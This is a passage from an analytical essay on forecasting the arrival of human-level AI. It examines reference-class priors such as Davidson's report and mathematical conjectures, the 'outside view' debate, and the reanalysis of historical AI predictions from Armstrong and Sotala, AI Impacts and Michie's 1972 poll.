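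The list of eleven is biased because it contains only successes, whereas the curriculum expert also remembered the teams that gave up. At face value, the list's median of 75 years gives a yearly chance of success of 1/76. If half of equally ambitious efforts never succeeded, the chance of success within 75 years drops to 25 percent and the yearly chance to 1/226. If three quarters never succeeded, the yearly chance drops to 1/526. Davidson recognises this bias and tries to allow for it in the conservative estimate, but without a list of the failures, the size of the correction is a guess.

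The successes do at least suggest that AI is not late. Their median time was 75 years, so six of the eleven took at least that long and were still unfinished at the age AI research is now.

#### Technologies that people are trying to build now

The next class checks whether the method predicts an absurd number of breakthroughs, as it would if it gave every ambitious project a good chance of success. Davidson supposes that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years. That gives each one, on average, less than a 5 percent chance of arriving in that time.

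For a technology that nobody had tried before, this would put the first-trial probability below 1/191. Davidson's upper bound is 1/100, which fits the same 5 percent if people had already been trying for about ninety years, because those failures would have lowered the initial chance. On the same assumption, expecting fewer than 0.25 arrivals gives a stricter bound of 1/300. Davidson puts very little weight on either figure. The principle seems sound, but the result depends on how many projects one counts as transformative.

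#### Developments that transformed work

Many people doubt AGI because its effects would be so large. Davidson quantifies this doubt by asking how often any technology has transformed work and society. AGI would be only one such technology, so its probability of arriving in a given year can be no higher than this frequency.

Davidson assumes that there have been two such developments, and the obvious candidates are farming and industry. He also assumes that the chance of one in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which gives an upper bound of 1/130. At that rate, two events imply that all of history contained about as much progress as 260 years at the modern pace. If every year since the beginning of farming counted equally, two events in about 10,000 years would give 1/5000. How years are counted therefore changes the bound almost fortyfold, and there are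 only two events to check the choice against. Davidson allows that there may even have been no developments comparable to AGI.

This bound is also hard to reconcile with the one for technologies now being attempted. A rate of 1/130 a year means about 0.08 transformative developments a decade, but the upper limit in the earlier calculation was 0.5, so "transformative" must mean something much weaker there. If ten technologies as important as farming or industry shared a rate of 1/130 a year, each would have a yearly chance of 1/1300, which is below Davidson's entire preferred range.

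#### Mathematical conjectures

The best data are for mathematical conjectures, statements that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures that AI Impacts collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020, with the dates when people posed and resolved them.

Some of the conjectures were still open, and dropping them would have made conjectures look easier to resolve than they are. AI Impacts used the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes them. For each age at which someone resolved a conjecture, the method calculates the fraction of conjectures open just before that age that remained open after it. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age estimates the fraction of all conjectures still open at that age. A conjecture posed sixty years ago and still open counts in the calculation only up to age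 sixty.

The resulting curve is close to an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which gives a yearly chance of 0.69/117, or about 1/170. Davidson uses this as the first-trial probability for AGI. A prior that starts at 1/170 with one virtual success has a median of 169 years rather than 117, because it allows for the possibility that AGI may be much harder than a typical conjecture.

Bergal lists several possible biases. People may be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, which would make the rate too high. Conjectures may also become famous because they are hard, which would make it too low. There are also few data points at the oldest ages. Davidson's main reservation is that proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI. Davidson finds conjectures the least informative reference class, even though they have the best data. There is no record of failures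 for the class Davidson finds most informative.

#### How far apart the answers are

The table applies each number to a forecaster who started counting in 1956 and has seen no AGI by the start of 2027. It uses one virtual success throughout.

| Class | Yearly chance at the start | Chance within ten years | Median years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific goals, optimistic | 1/50 | 7.7% | 120 |
| Technologies now attempted, looser upper bound | under 1/100 | under 5.6% | over 170 |
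| Developments that transformed work | under 1/130 | under 4.8% | over 200 |
| Mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 4.0% | 240 |
| Scientific goals, conservative | 1/300 | 2.6% | 370 |
| Scientific goals, lower bound | over 1/3000 | over 0.3% | under 3,070 |

The highest ten-year figure is about 24 times the lowest, even though both come from the same reference class. Forecasters who agree that AGI is an ambitious goal of a scientific field can therefore still make very different forecasts if they disagree about how often such goals fail.

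### Other classes for AI

Forecasters can draw opposite conclusions from economic history depending on how far back they look. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky considers AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, which might make the world economy grow by 100 percent a year or more. The economy has grown by a few percent a year over the past two centuries, so a jump of that size looks very unlikely. But over all of human history, growth has mostly accelerated. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* projects this longer trend forward and puts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky uses the projection to question whether steady growth is the normal case, but doesn't rely on its dates.

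Hanson, the economist who reviewed Davidson's report, used the same long history in a 2000 paper, *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes*. The world economy grew first through hunting, then farming, then industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the one before and multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. Hanson concluded that this pattern weakly suggests another jump within a century. Output grows by a factor of a few hundred in about eight doublings, which take about 140 years at 4 percent growth. If another jump does come, AI may not be the cause. Hanson's reference class probably contains the same two events as Davidson's class of developments that transformed work, farming and industry. But Hanson looks at how much the economy grew between jumps, while Davidson weights years by technological progress, so people who agree on the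 members of a class may still get different forecasts.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* puts AI in a more ordinary class, general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Electricity took decades to change how factories worked because owners had to reorganise buildings, jobs and management around it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. This class is useful for forecasting when AI will do most jobs in practice, but much less useful for forecasting when it will be able to do them, which is what human-level AI means here. We can't infer much about how long electricity took to invent from how long it took to spread through factories.

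Reviewers of Davidson's report suggested a gloomier comparison, "crazy-hard ancient ambitions". Their examples were immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply, and flying to the moon. Davidson gives no success rate for these, but here is a rough one. If people have wanted all six for about 2,500 years and have achieved only the moon flight, there has been one success in about 15,000 years, adding together the years for each ambition. If only the years since 1800 count, because nobody could make a serious attempt earlier, there has been one in about 1,300.

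These ambitions have the opposite bias to the eleven successes, because people remember them mainly for being hard. Flying to the moon might not have been on the list if the Apollo programme had succeeded before anyone thought of moon flight as an impossible dream. Whether alchemy counts as a failure depends on the word "cheaply", because physicists have turned lead into gold, but only in tiny amounts and at enormous cost. Davidson's definition of AGI similarly requires that the machine cost no more than a person.

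### When AI changed the rate

By the end of 2026, the mathematical conjectures had become a good example of how a reference class can fail. If each open problem has a 1/170 chance of being solved in a year, we would expect about 0.6 solutions a year from 100 problems, or 0.3 in six months. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 solutions among the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI.

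If the 1/170 rate had still applied and the problems were independent, the chance of 32 or more solutions would have been less than one in 10^50, so it is more likely that the rate had changed. Solving 32 of 100 problems in half a year corresponds to a half-life of about eleven months, compared with 117 years in AI Impacts' data.

AI Impacts took conjectures that Wikipedia mentions, whereas djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them. A ranking by mentions might favour problems that were about to be solved, or that attracted attention because of their solution. But this bias can't explain much of the gap, because even if the 32 were the only solutions among the top 1,000 problems, we would expect only three at the 1/170 rate.

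The old rate also seems to have been reasonable while people were solving the problems. It implies about twenty solutions to 100 such problems between 1992 and 2025, and djbinder's count for those years was below 32, with at most four in any one year. A forecaster looking at one famous problem would not have noticed anything odd either. The Riemann hypothesis was 167 years old when AI helped to prove it in November 2026, and under the 117-year half-life more than a third of conjectures last that long. But a forecaster using this class could not have predicted so many solutions at once.

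A larger set of problems shows the same change. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that the company gave to a model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 234 problems. At 1/170 a year, about 24 of 4,000 problems would be solved annually, so the release contained about ten years' worth of solutions. Many of these problems are surely less famous than the ones on Wikipedia, and probably easier. Estimating how often AI solves open problems also requires choosing a reference class, because the success rate depends on which problems are counted. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, while 372 out of 4,000 is only 9 percent.

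The conjectures became a bad reference class because the rate of 1/170 measured how fast human mathematicians solved problems. Forecasters used that rate to estimate how long AI would take, but AI then began solving the problems too, which changed the rate. A past frequency is a good guide only while the process that produced it continues, and forecasters can't tell from a reference class alone that the process is about to change.

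This does not show that 1/170 was a bad starting probability for AGI, because the failed forecast was about conjectures, not human-level AI. It would also be a mistake to put the new rate into Davidson's formula. A yearly rate based on the last six months would give AGI a better than even chance of arriving within the next year, and the only basis for that estimate would be an analogy between AGI and a theorem. The mathematical results are important evidence of what AI can do, but a forecaster who also used them to raise the base rate for hard problems would be counting them twice.

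The classes made up of technologies may also become outdated. Davidson's eleven successes took a median of 75 years when people did all the research. If AI takes over a large part of research, including research on AI, that median will describe a way of doing science that no longer exists. The figures from these classes are therefore much more useful to a forecaster in 1956 than to one in 2026.

### The dispute over the method

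Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this use of the outside view in a 2010 essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The method works well for predicting, for example, when students will finish an assignment, because the new case is so similar to past ones. Advanced AI is so unusual that one person can compare it to the industrial revolution and another to failed doomsday prophecies. If each then insists on their own class and refuses to discuss how AI works, the argument stops. People in this debate call the exchange "reference class tennis".

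The mathematical conjectures support Yudkowsky's point. A forecaster could not have foreseen what happened in 2026 just from how long conjectures had lasted, but might have by looking at what AI systems were learning to do. But people can keep arguing after they have each chosen a class. Someone who prefers the industrial revolution can say which features AI shares with it and why those features affect the date, and then the two sides are arguing about causes.

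Kokotajlo, the forecaster who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, that people had begun to use "outside view" for many things besides reference classes, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for suspected bias and distrusting ideas that sound strange. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts does not automatically support any of these. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method used.

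This is good advice, and it applies to Davidson, who describes the report as taking an outside view. Only the mathematical conjectures come close to Flyvbjerg's procedure, which uses a class of past cases and a measured distribution. The estimate for ambitious scientific goals is a judgement informed by eleven examples, and the limit on breakthroughs per decade is mostly intuition. Those may be sensible ways to choose a prior, but the record on railway budgets is little evidence for them.

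Karnofsky uses reference classes more modestly, to set the burden of proof. When a claim sounds too wild to believe, there is usually some simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, almost no start-ups become the next Google, so a founder who predicts it starts from a low probability and needs unusually good evidence to overcome it.

The burden of proof still depends on the reference class. Karnofsky thinks there is a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history, partly because of AI. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and a century chosen at random has less than a one in ten million chance of being the most important. To raise that to 15 percent, the evidence would have to be well over a million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. But Karnofsky points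 out that if people ever spread through the galaxy, they will probably start fairly early. A 10 percent chance of starting within the next 100 centuries gives each of those centuries about a one in a thousand chance of being the one when it starts. From there, the evidence has to be only about 180 times more likely if the claim is true.

Forecasting the arrival of AI itself requires much less evidence. In 2021, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two-thirds, while Davidson's central estimate for AGI was 20 percent. To move from Davidson's estimate to Karnofsky's, a forecaster needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if AI is coming this century as if it isn't. That is strong evidence, but detailed knowledge of a technology can easily supply it. These priors are probably most useful for showing how much other evidence a forecaster needs before her date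 is reasonable.

Davidson's defence is that several weak arguments can together narrow the range, even if none deserves much trust alone. The forecaster lists the reference classes, gets a number from each, and weights the numbers by relevance, either formally or by judgement. Davidson thinks a reasonable person could differ from the individual numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction. When the classes disagree, the forecaster should also be less sure of the rate and use fewer virtual successes. Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, helped Davidson make this connection.

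The defence is stronger against high estimates than against low ones. Two of the four classes supply only upper bounds, and a yearly chance of one in a million satisfies both. The class of conjectures gives a point estimate that Davidson hardly trusts. The lower bound of 1/3000 therefore depends only on the class of ambitious scientific goals, which draws on a list of successes. A sceptic who thinks AGI is more like immortality than like those successes has no reason to accept that bound.

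Averaging limits that sceptic's effect on the forecast better than the bound does. Suppose a forecaster had given equal weight in 1956 to Davidson's conservative 1/300 and to the ancient ambitions at 1/15,000. At the start of 2027, her chance of AGI within ten years is 1.2 percent, compared with 2.6 percent from the 1/300 alone. It would still be 1.2 percent if nothing in the pessimistic class had ever succeeded, because that class already contributes almost nothing. If she had paired the 1/300 with the optimistic 1/50 instead, her forecast would be 4.3 percent. To get far below 1 percent, she has to give the pessimistic class most of the weight. She then needs an argument that AGI belongs with immortality and teleportation, and counting past cases cannot provide one.

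## Do predictions made decades apart look alike?

The complaint that human-level AI is always about twenty years away can be checked against old predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. People who repeat the complaint often cite their results, which support it less well than they first appear to.

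### Ninety-five dates

The predictions came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, which he called its median estimate. If someone gave a year with a 50 percent chance, he used that year. He took the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. He did not adjust the dates people gave for partial or superintelligent AI, because there were about as many predictions of one as of the other.

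Armstrong also had to judge whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the example of one person who says that AI will come "in about 100 years" and another who says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but Armstrong's method could put their estimates fifty years apart.

Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 percent) put AI 16 to 25 years away. The rest varied widely. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven people gave dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer to predict AI in that range. Müller and Bostrom (2016) make a stronger claim in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, writing that predictions tend to cluster around 25 years away, "no matter at what point in time one asks".

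The cluster of predictions about twenty years ahead can't show that predictions made decades apart look alike, because people made most of them within twenty years of one another. Armstrong's estimates have a median of 2030, which was 25 years away in 2005 and 16 years away in 2014. People who always predicted 2030 would therefore produce the same cluster as people who always said "about twenty years". To tell the two groups apart, we need many predictions from much earlier, and the collection has few.

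### The misread column

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions. Of 62 experts, 21 predicted AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of 33 non-experts. They took this as a strong hint that both groups were guessing the same way.

This finding came from a mistake with a spreadsheet. Grace (2016) noted in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. One column recorded how each person reached their prediction, and 62 entries read "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts told them. The other 33 predictions came from experts who gave reasons, non-experts who used some other method, and a few people whose method was unclear.

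The two groups therefore overlapped, with I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber appearing in both. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist whose 1970 article contained the quotation that Minsky denied, counted as an expert. The comparison actually found that predictions looked much the same whether or not they came with reasons. Grace doesn't find this surprising, since Kurzweil's date, for example, hardly depends on whether he mentions computer hardware on a given occasion.

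Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictors' occupation. "AGI researchers" here means people who work directly on general intelligence, not AI researchers in general.

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse. He still sees a tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except "others". The tendency is weaker than the original cluster, since 36 percent of predictions now fall in a fifteen-year range instead of a ten-year one. An exponential curve with a median of thirty years, which has no cluster, would put 23 percent of predictions in that range and 18 percent beyond 75 years. In a collection of 65, about eight more predictions fall in the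 range than the curve would put there.

In a 2016 reply also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala accepted the correction but still concluded that experts are poor at predicting AI. He pointed out that experts still disagree widely, that many past predictions have failed, and that psychologists would not expect anyone to get good at a task with so little feedback. These are all reasons to doubt the predictions, but only the failures are relevant to whether old and new predictions look alike.

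### Just in time for the predictor

Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives. Kevin Kelly, the editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, the idea goes back to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected all the public predictions she could find that people would copy their minds into computers. The predicted dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy, but nobody kept the data.

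The theory that people predict human-level AI will arrive near the ends of their own lives fits the data badly. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of these put AI's arrival within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts compared predictors' ages with the number of years they expected AI to take. If the theory were right, each extra year of age would shorten the expected wait by about a year, and the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, practically zero.

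Both results could be true, since they concern different subjects. Copying a mind into a computer might save the person from death, so people have an obvious reason to hope that it becomes possible before they die. Human-level AI offers a way to avoid death much less directly.

### Before and after 2000

AI Impacts then cleaned the collection, which shrank from 95 predictions to 65. The researchers removed summaries of surveys, duplicates, statements that did not concern general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years. They also added a few that Wang and Potter had missed. They replaced Armstrong's medians with the earliest year by which a statement implied that AI was more likely than not.

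Some of the original entries recorded one view and left out the opposing ones. AI Impacts (2015) describes a bet between Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's prediction but not Kapor's. Several other entries gave a horizon of seventy years because someone had asked a group whether AI would come within seventy years, much later or never, and the collection included only those who chose seventy. If the option had been forty years, the same people might have given forty-year predictions.

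In the cleaned collection, the correlation between the date a prediction was made and its horizon is 0.13. The correlation would be about zero if the typical horizon never changed, and strongly negative if people kept to a fixed date, because each later prediction would be closer to that date. The observed 0.13 seems to support unchanging horizons, but the estimate is imprecise. With about sixty predictions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, and a few people who predicted extremely distant dates can change the estimate a lot.

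AI Impacts also compared predictions made before 2000 with later ones. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed between the two groups by at most about 15 percentage points. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so AI Impacts concluded that the two distributions were very similar.

They may be, but the comparison could have missed a large change because it involves only 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With samples of that size, the usual test for a difference between two distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, gives a significant result at the 5 percent level only if the two cumulative distributions are nearly 40 percentage points apart somewhere. If the median horizon had doubled from 20 to 40 years, and horizons were exponentially distributed in both periods, the underlying distributions would be at most 25 points apart,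 and the test would usually miss the change.

The median dates for each group suggest that some horizons did change. The number of predictions is in brackets.

| Group | Made before 2000 | Made since 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 1988 (7) | 2051 (16) |
| Futurists | 2031 (8) | 2030 (6) |
| AGI researchers | none | 2033 (13) |
| Others | 2036 (3) | 2101 (6) |
| All | 2024 (18) | 2042 (41) |

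The AI researchers' median date moved 63 years later. That is about as long as the whole period the collection covers, so their horizons must have grown. The futurists' date hardly moved, so their horizons must have shrunk. These groups are tiny, and AI Impacts warns against reading much into them. But they show how a collection can look steady overall while groups within it move in opposite directions. The mix of forecasters also changed, because the later period includes 13 AGI researchers, who tend to be optimists, and the earlier period has none.

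All six predictions from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of thirty years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. AI Impacts concludes that public predictions from before 1980 were systematically more optimistic than later ones. This evidence is a little weaker if someone noticed the pattern on a graph before calculating the odds, but it still counts against the idea that people have always predicted the same number of years.

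### What researchers expected in 1972

A poll from the same period gives a very different picture. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reports a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Donald Michie ran the poll himself. Michie, who led a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, thought that nobody yet had an objective basis for such forecasts and offered the poll only as a sample of opinion.

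Of those who answered Michie's poll, 27 percent said twenty years or less, 32 percent said between twenty and fifty, and 42 percent said more than fifty, according to figures Muehlhauser took from a clearer account of the poll. (Müller and Bostrom reprint the results as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people.) Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and a median of fifty years. Of ten surveys since 2005, most had medians of twenty to forty years, and only two had medians longer than Michie's.

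The figure of fifty years is imprecise because respondents seem to have had only five possible answers: 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. A person who expected AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. If everyone who answered 50 had rounded up from estimates spread evenly between 20 and 50, the median would be about forty years. Even so, nearly three quarters of these researchers expected to wait more than twenty years, at a time when their field was supposedly full of wild optimism. The fifty years ended in 2022, so about six in ten respondents were too optimistic, while the other four in ten, who answered more than 50 years, have been right so far.

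These 63 people outnumber the six early predictors by about ten to one. The poll also seems less open to selection, because people who publish predictions choose to do so. AI Impacts explains that someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and that publishers prefer the more alarming book. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later, although the differences ranged from two years earlier to 23 years later. A ten-year bias would explain part of the gap between the six predictors and Michie's respondents, but probably not all of it.

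The original collection included Michie's poll of 63 people as a single prediction. It also seems to have included the poll twice, since another entry came from a paper that reported the same results. The 63 respondents therefore had about as much influence on the early part of the record as two people who had each published a guess.

### How optimistic the founders were

Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism about AI between 1956 and 1973. Some of the founders seem to have expected human-level AI within a couple of decades, for reasons that were not very good. Some thought that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, and many assumed that it would take only a few years to find out how people think. Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, set up the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent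 machine in a decade.

Others at the time were unconvinced. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce answered each point and did not change his mind. When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could do with the right program, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

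Neither Pierce nor Shannon gave a year, so neither could appear in a collection of dated predictions. Their absence probably makes the 1960s look more optimistic than they were. Muehlhauser suspects that the sceptics had less reason to write about the subject, since most early AI papers don't mention how soon human-level AI might come.

The optimists also changed their minds. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Most researchers had realised by the early or middle 1970s how hard the problem was, and few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Excitement returned in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser judges that it was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Even then, senior researchers worried about another disappointment, and the phrase "AI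 winter" comes from their 1984 panel discussion about this.

Wang and Potter's search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. Two were by Moravec and one was by David Waltz, and both men based their predictions on the growth of computing power. If researchers had kept saying "twenty years" throughout the 1970s and 1980s, we would expect to find many more.

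### Why failed predictions tend to be short

As further evidence that little had changed, Armstrong and Sotala compared the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed with the whole collection. The horizons were spread in much the same way in both, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

The trouble is that nobody can say that a prediction has failed until its date has passed. A thirty-year prediction from 2000 was still open in 2012, while a ten-year prediction from the same day was not. Statisticians call this censoring, and it also affected the open mathematical conjectures described earlier. AI Impacts illustrates the effect with an imaginary case. In 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. With one person for each horizon, this is how things stand at the end of 2010:

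| Made in | Ten years | Twenty years | Thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | failed in 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 |
| 1990 | failed in 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 |
| 2000 | failed in 2010 | open until 2020 | open until 2030 |

The nine predictions include three each for ten, twenty and thirty years. The six that failed are all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Failed predictions are shorter on average than the rest because short predictions fail sooner, even though the forecasters' habits didn't change.

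So if people's habits stay the same, the failed predictions should not look like the whole collection. Suppose they do match once we add the predictions made in 2010. The collection must then contain three ten-year predictions and two twenty-year predictions for every thirty-year one. It already has three thirty-year predictions, so it needs nine ten-year and six twenty-year predictions in total. That means six people in 2010 predicted ten years, three predicted twenty, and nobody predicted thirty. The average horizon would have dropped from twenty years to about thirteen. A match between failed and total predictions is therefore a sign that later predictions became shorter, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded.

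The distortion is larger when horizons are long compared with the time between predictions. If the three groups had made their predictions a century apart, nearly all of each group's predictions would have failed before the next group began, and there would be almost no distortion. In the real collection, the horizons and the gaps between groups are both around twenty years, so the distortion could be large.

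This doesn't prove that predictions became shorter. AI Impacts points out that the direct comparison of predictions before and after 2000 found no such change. The most likely explanation is that 15 failed predictions are too few to show whether there was a match. In the imaginary case, 15 failures would divide into seven or eight predictions of ten years, five of twenty and two or three of thirty. A set with the same proportions as the whole would have five of each. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small, and a reader comparing two small bar charts by eye would be unlikely to tell the two sets apart.

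Sotala's remaining point, that many past predictions have failed, has the same problem. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that anyone can check must have failed, however well or badly people forecast.

### How much evidence there is

The polls from before 2012 show how far answers can vary even within a few years. Müller and Bostrom list several besides Michie's:

| Poll | Respondents | Event | Median wait |
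|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists, 1972 | 63 | Intelligence at adult human level | about 40 to 50 years |
| Dartmouth anniversary conference, 2006 | 123 | Machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence | over 50 years |
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | A machine passes the Turing test | 31 years |
| Winter Intelligence Conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 39 years |

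At the 2006 conference, 41 percent said it would take more than 50 years and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Only 7 percent expected it within 25 years, whereas 27 percent of Michie's respondents had expected human-level intelligence within 20. Three years later, people at the AGI conference gave a median of 31 years. Expert opinion probably did not change that much in three years. The 2009 respondents were a different group answering a question about a different event, and a comparison between 1972 and 2011 has the same problem.

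The public predictions are no better in this respect. Of the 65 in the cleaned collection, Muehlhauser traces 46 to three sources. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close group of futurists who met in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. People who talk to each other tend to arrive at similar dates, so 18 predictions from that group are much less informative than 18 from strangers would be. Muehlhauser adds that if the people searching for predictions had known more machine-learning researchers and fewer futurists, they might have found quite different predictions.

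The evidence that horizons have stayed the same is therefore weak. It consists of a handful of early predictions, almost none from the next twenty years, and then several dozen from a short period and a few social circles. These predictions are consistent with a typical horizon that stayed at a few decades or one that doubled. AI Impacts likewise treats the similarity between old and new predictions as only weak evidence against the forecasters, even before considering that some priors look the same after time passes.

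Experts probably haven't said "twenty years" in every decade since the 1950s, despite the popular complaint that they have. The early enthusiasts who published dates were more optimistic than later predictors, most of the researchers polled in 1972 expected a wait of more than twenty years, and hardly anyone published a date between 1971 and 1992. More recently, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) finds that over about five years, expert forecasts of AGI moved substantially from the middle of the century towards the near term.

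## What an unchanged horizon shows about the forecasters

The surviving predictions are too few to show that horizons have stayed the same. But suppose one forecaster had said that human-level AI was twenty years away every time she was asked from 1956 to 2016. Her record could mean that she ignored sixty years of evidence, but she could also have arrived at it in two more reasonable ways.

A forecaster may have had a memoryless prior with a median of twenty years and heard no news. She would then have no reason to change her answer.

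Critics say the horizon stays unchanged because forecasters habitually name dates that are near enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to check soon. AI Impacts calls this a fixed-period bias. It finds weak evidence that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead, but little evidence that a bias is the cause.

She may instead have learned a great deal. If she was unsure how hard human-level AI would be to build, each year without it should have lengthened her horizon, while faster computers and better programs should have shortened it. If the two effects were about equal, her horizon would have stayed at twenty years.

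All three explanations predict the same flat line, so the line can't help us choose between them. They differ in how her horizon should respond when something else changes:

| What changes | Memoryless prior | Habit | Good news offsetting the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decade passes without progress | Stays at 20 years | Stays at 20 years | Gets longer |
| Researchers make a major breakthrough | Gets shorter | Stays at 20 years | Gets shorter |
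| Someone asks about a harder task | Gets longer | Stays near 20 years | Gets longer |

The evidence on real forecasters fits the habit rather badly. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave dates about seventy years apart for two similar questions, so they don't give the same number whatever they are asked. If forecasters chose dates to outlast their careers, as Bostrom suggested, older ones should name shorter horizons, but AI Impacts found almost no relation between horizon and age. McCarthy's horizon also lengthened after disappointing years, as did those of AI researchers in general, though that sample was tiny.

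Some people who publish predictions may still choose their dates for effect. Public statements do have shorter horizons than survey answers, but optimists are more willing to publish, which would produce the same gap even if nobody did this.

### How much a constant horizon can hide

The memoryless explanation has a limit, because the forecaster's early answers also implied how likely a long wait was. If her median is always twenty years away, each twenty-year period has a one-half chance of passing without human-level AI. The chance of sixty years without it is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 8, which is low but not low enough to prove her wrong.

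A second forecaster also says "twenty years" in 1956 but is very unsure of the hazard rate. This forecaster has the gamma prior with α = 1 and β = 20, so the median remaining wait after t years without human-level AI is 20 + t years.

| Years without AI | Chance of so long a wait, sure of the rate | Chance of so long a wait, unsure | Median years left, unsure | Hazard rate, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
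| 0 | 100% | 100% | 20 | 5.0% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 40 | 2.5% |
| 40 | 25% | 33% | 60 | 1.7% |
| 60 | 12.5% | 25% | 80 | 1.25% |

After sixty years the unsure forecaster should say "eighty years". If she still says "twenty" and is reasoning correctly, she must have seen evidence that quadrupled her estimate of the hazard rate, from 1.25 percent a year back to 5 percent, even though her answer hasn't changed.

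The fourfold figure assumes that all the progress comes in the sixtieth year. If progress comes gradually, the forecaster needs much more of it to keep her forecast unchanged, because each improvement makes the following years without human-level AI more surprising. Suppose she never counts on future progress and says "twenty years" at every date from 1956 to 2016. Progress then has to multiply the chance of arrival by about 1.05 every year, or by about twenty over the whole period.

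The long wait is only weak evidence about which forecaster had the better prior. The unsure forecaster gave it a 1 in 4 chance and the other gave it 1 in 8, so it favours the unsure forecaster by only two to one. The better objection to the memoryless explanation is that it requires two unlikely things at once. The forecaster must have been nearly certain of the rate in 1956, and sixty years of research must have given her no reason to change it. Someone who has said "twenty years" since 1956 may therefore have learned nothing, or may have raised her estimate of the chance of AI twentyfold to offset the years that passed without it.

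### Dates that slip without bias

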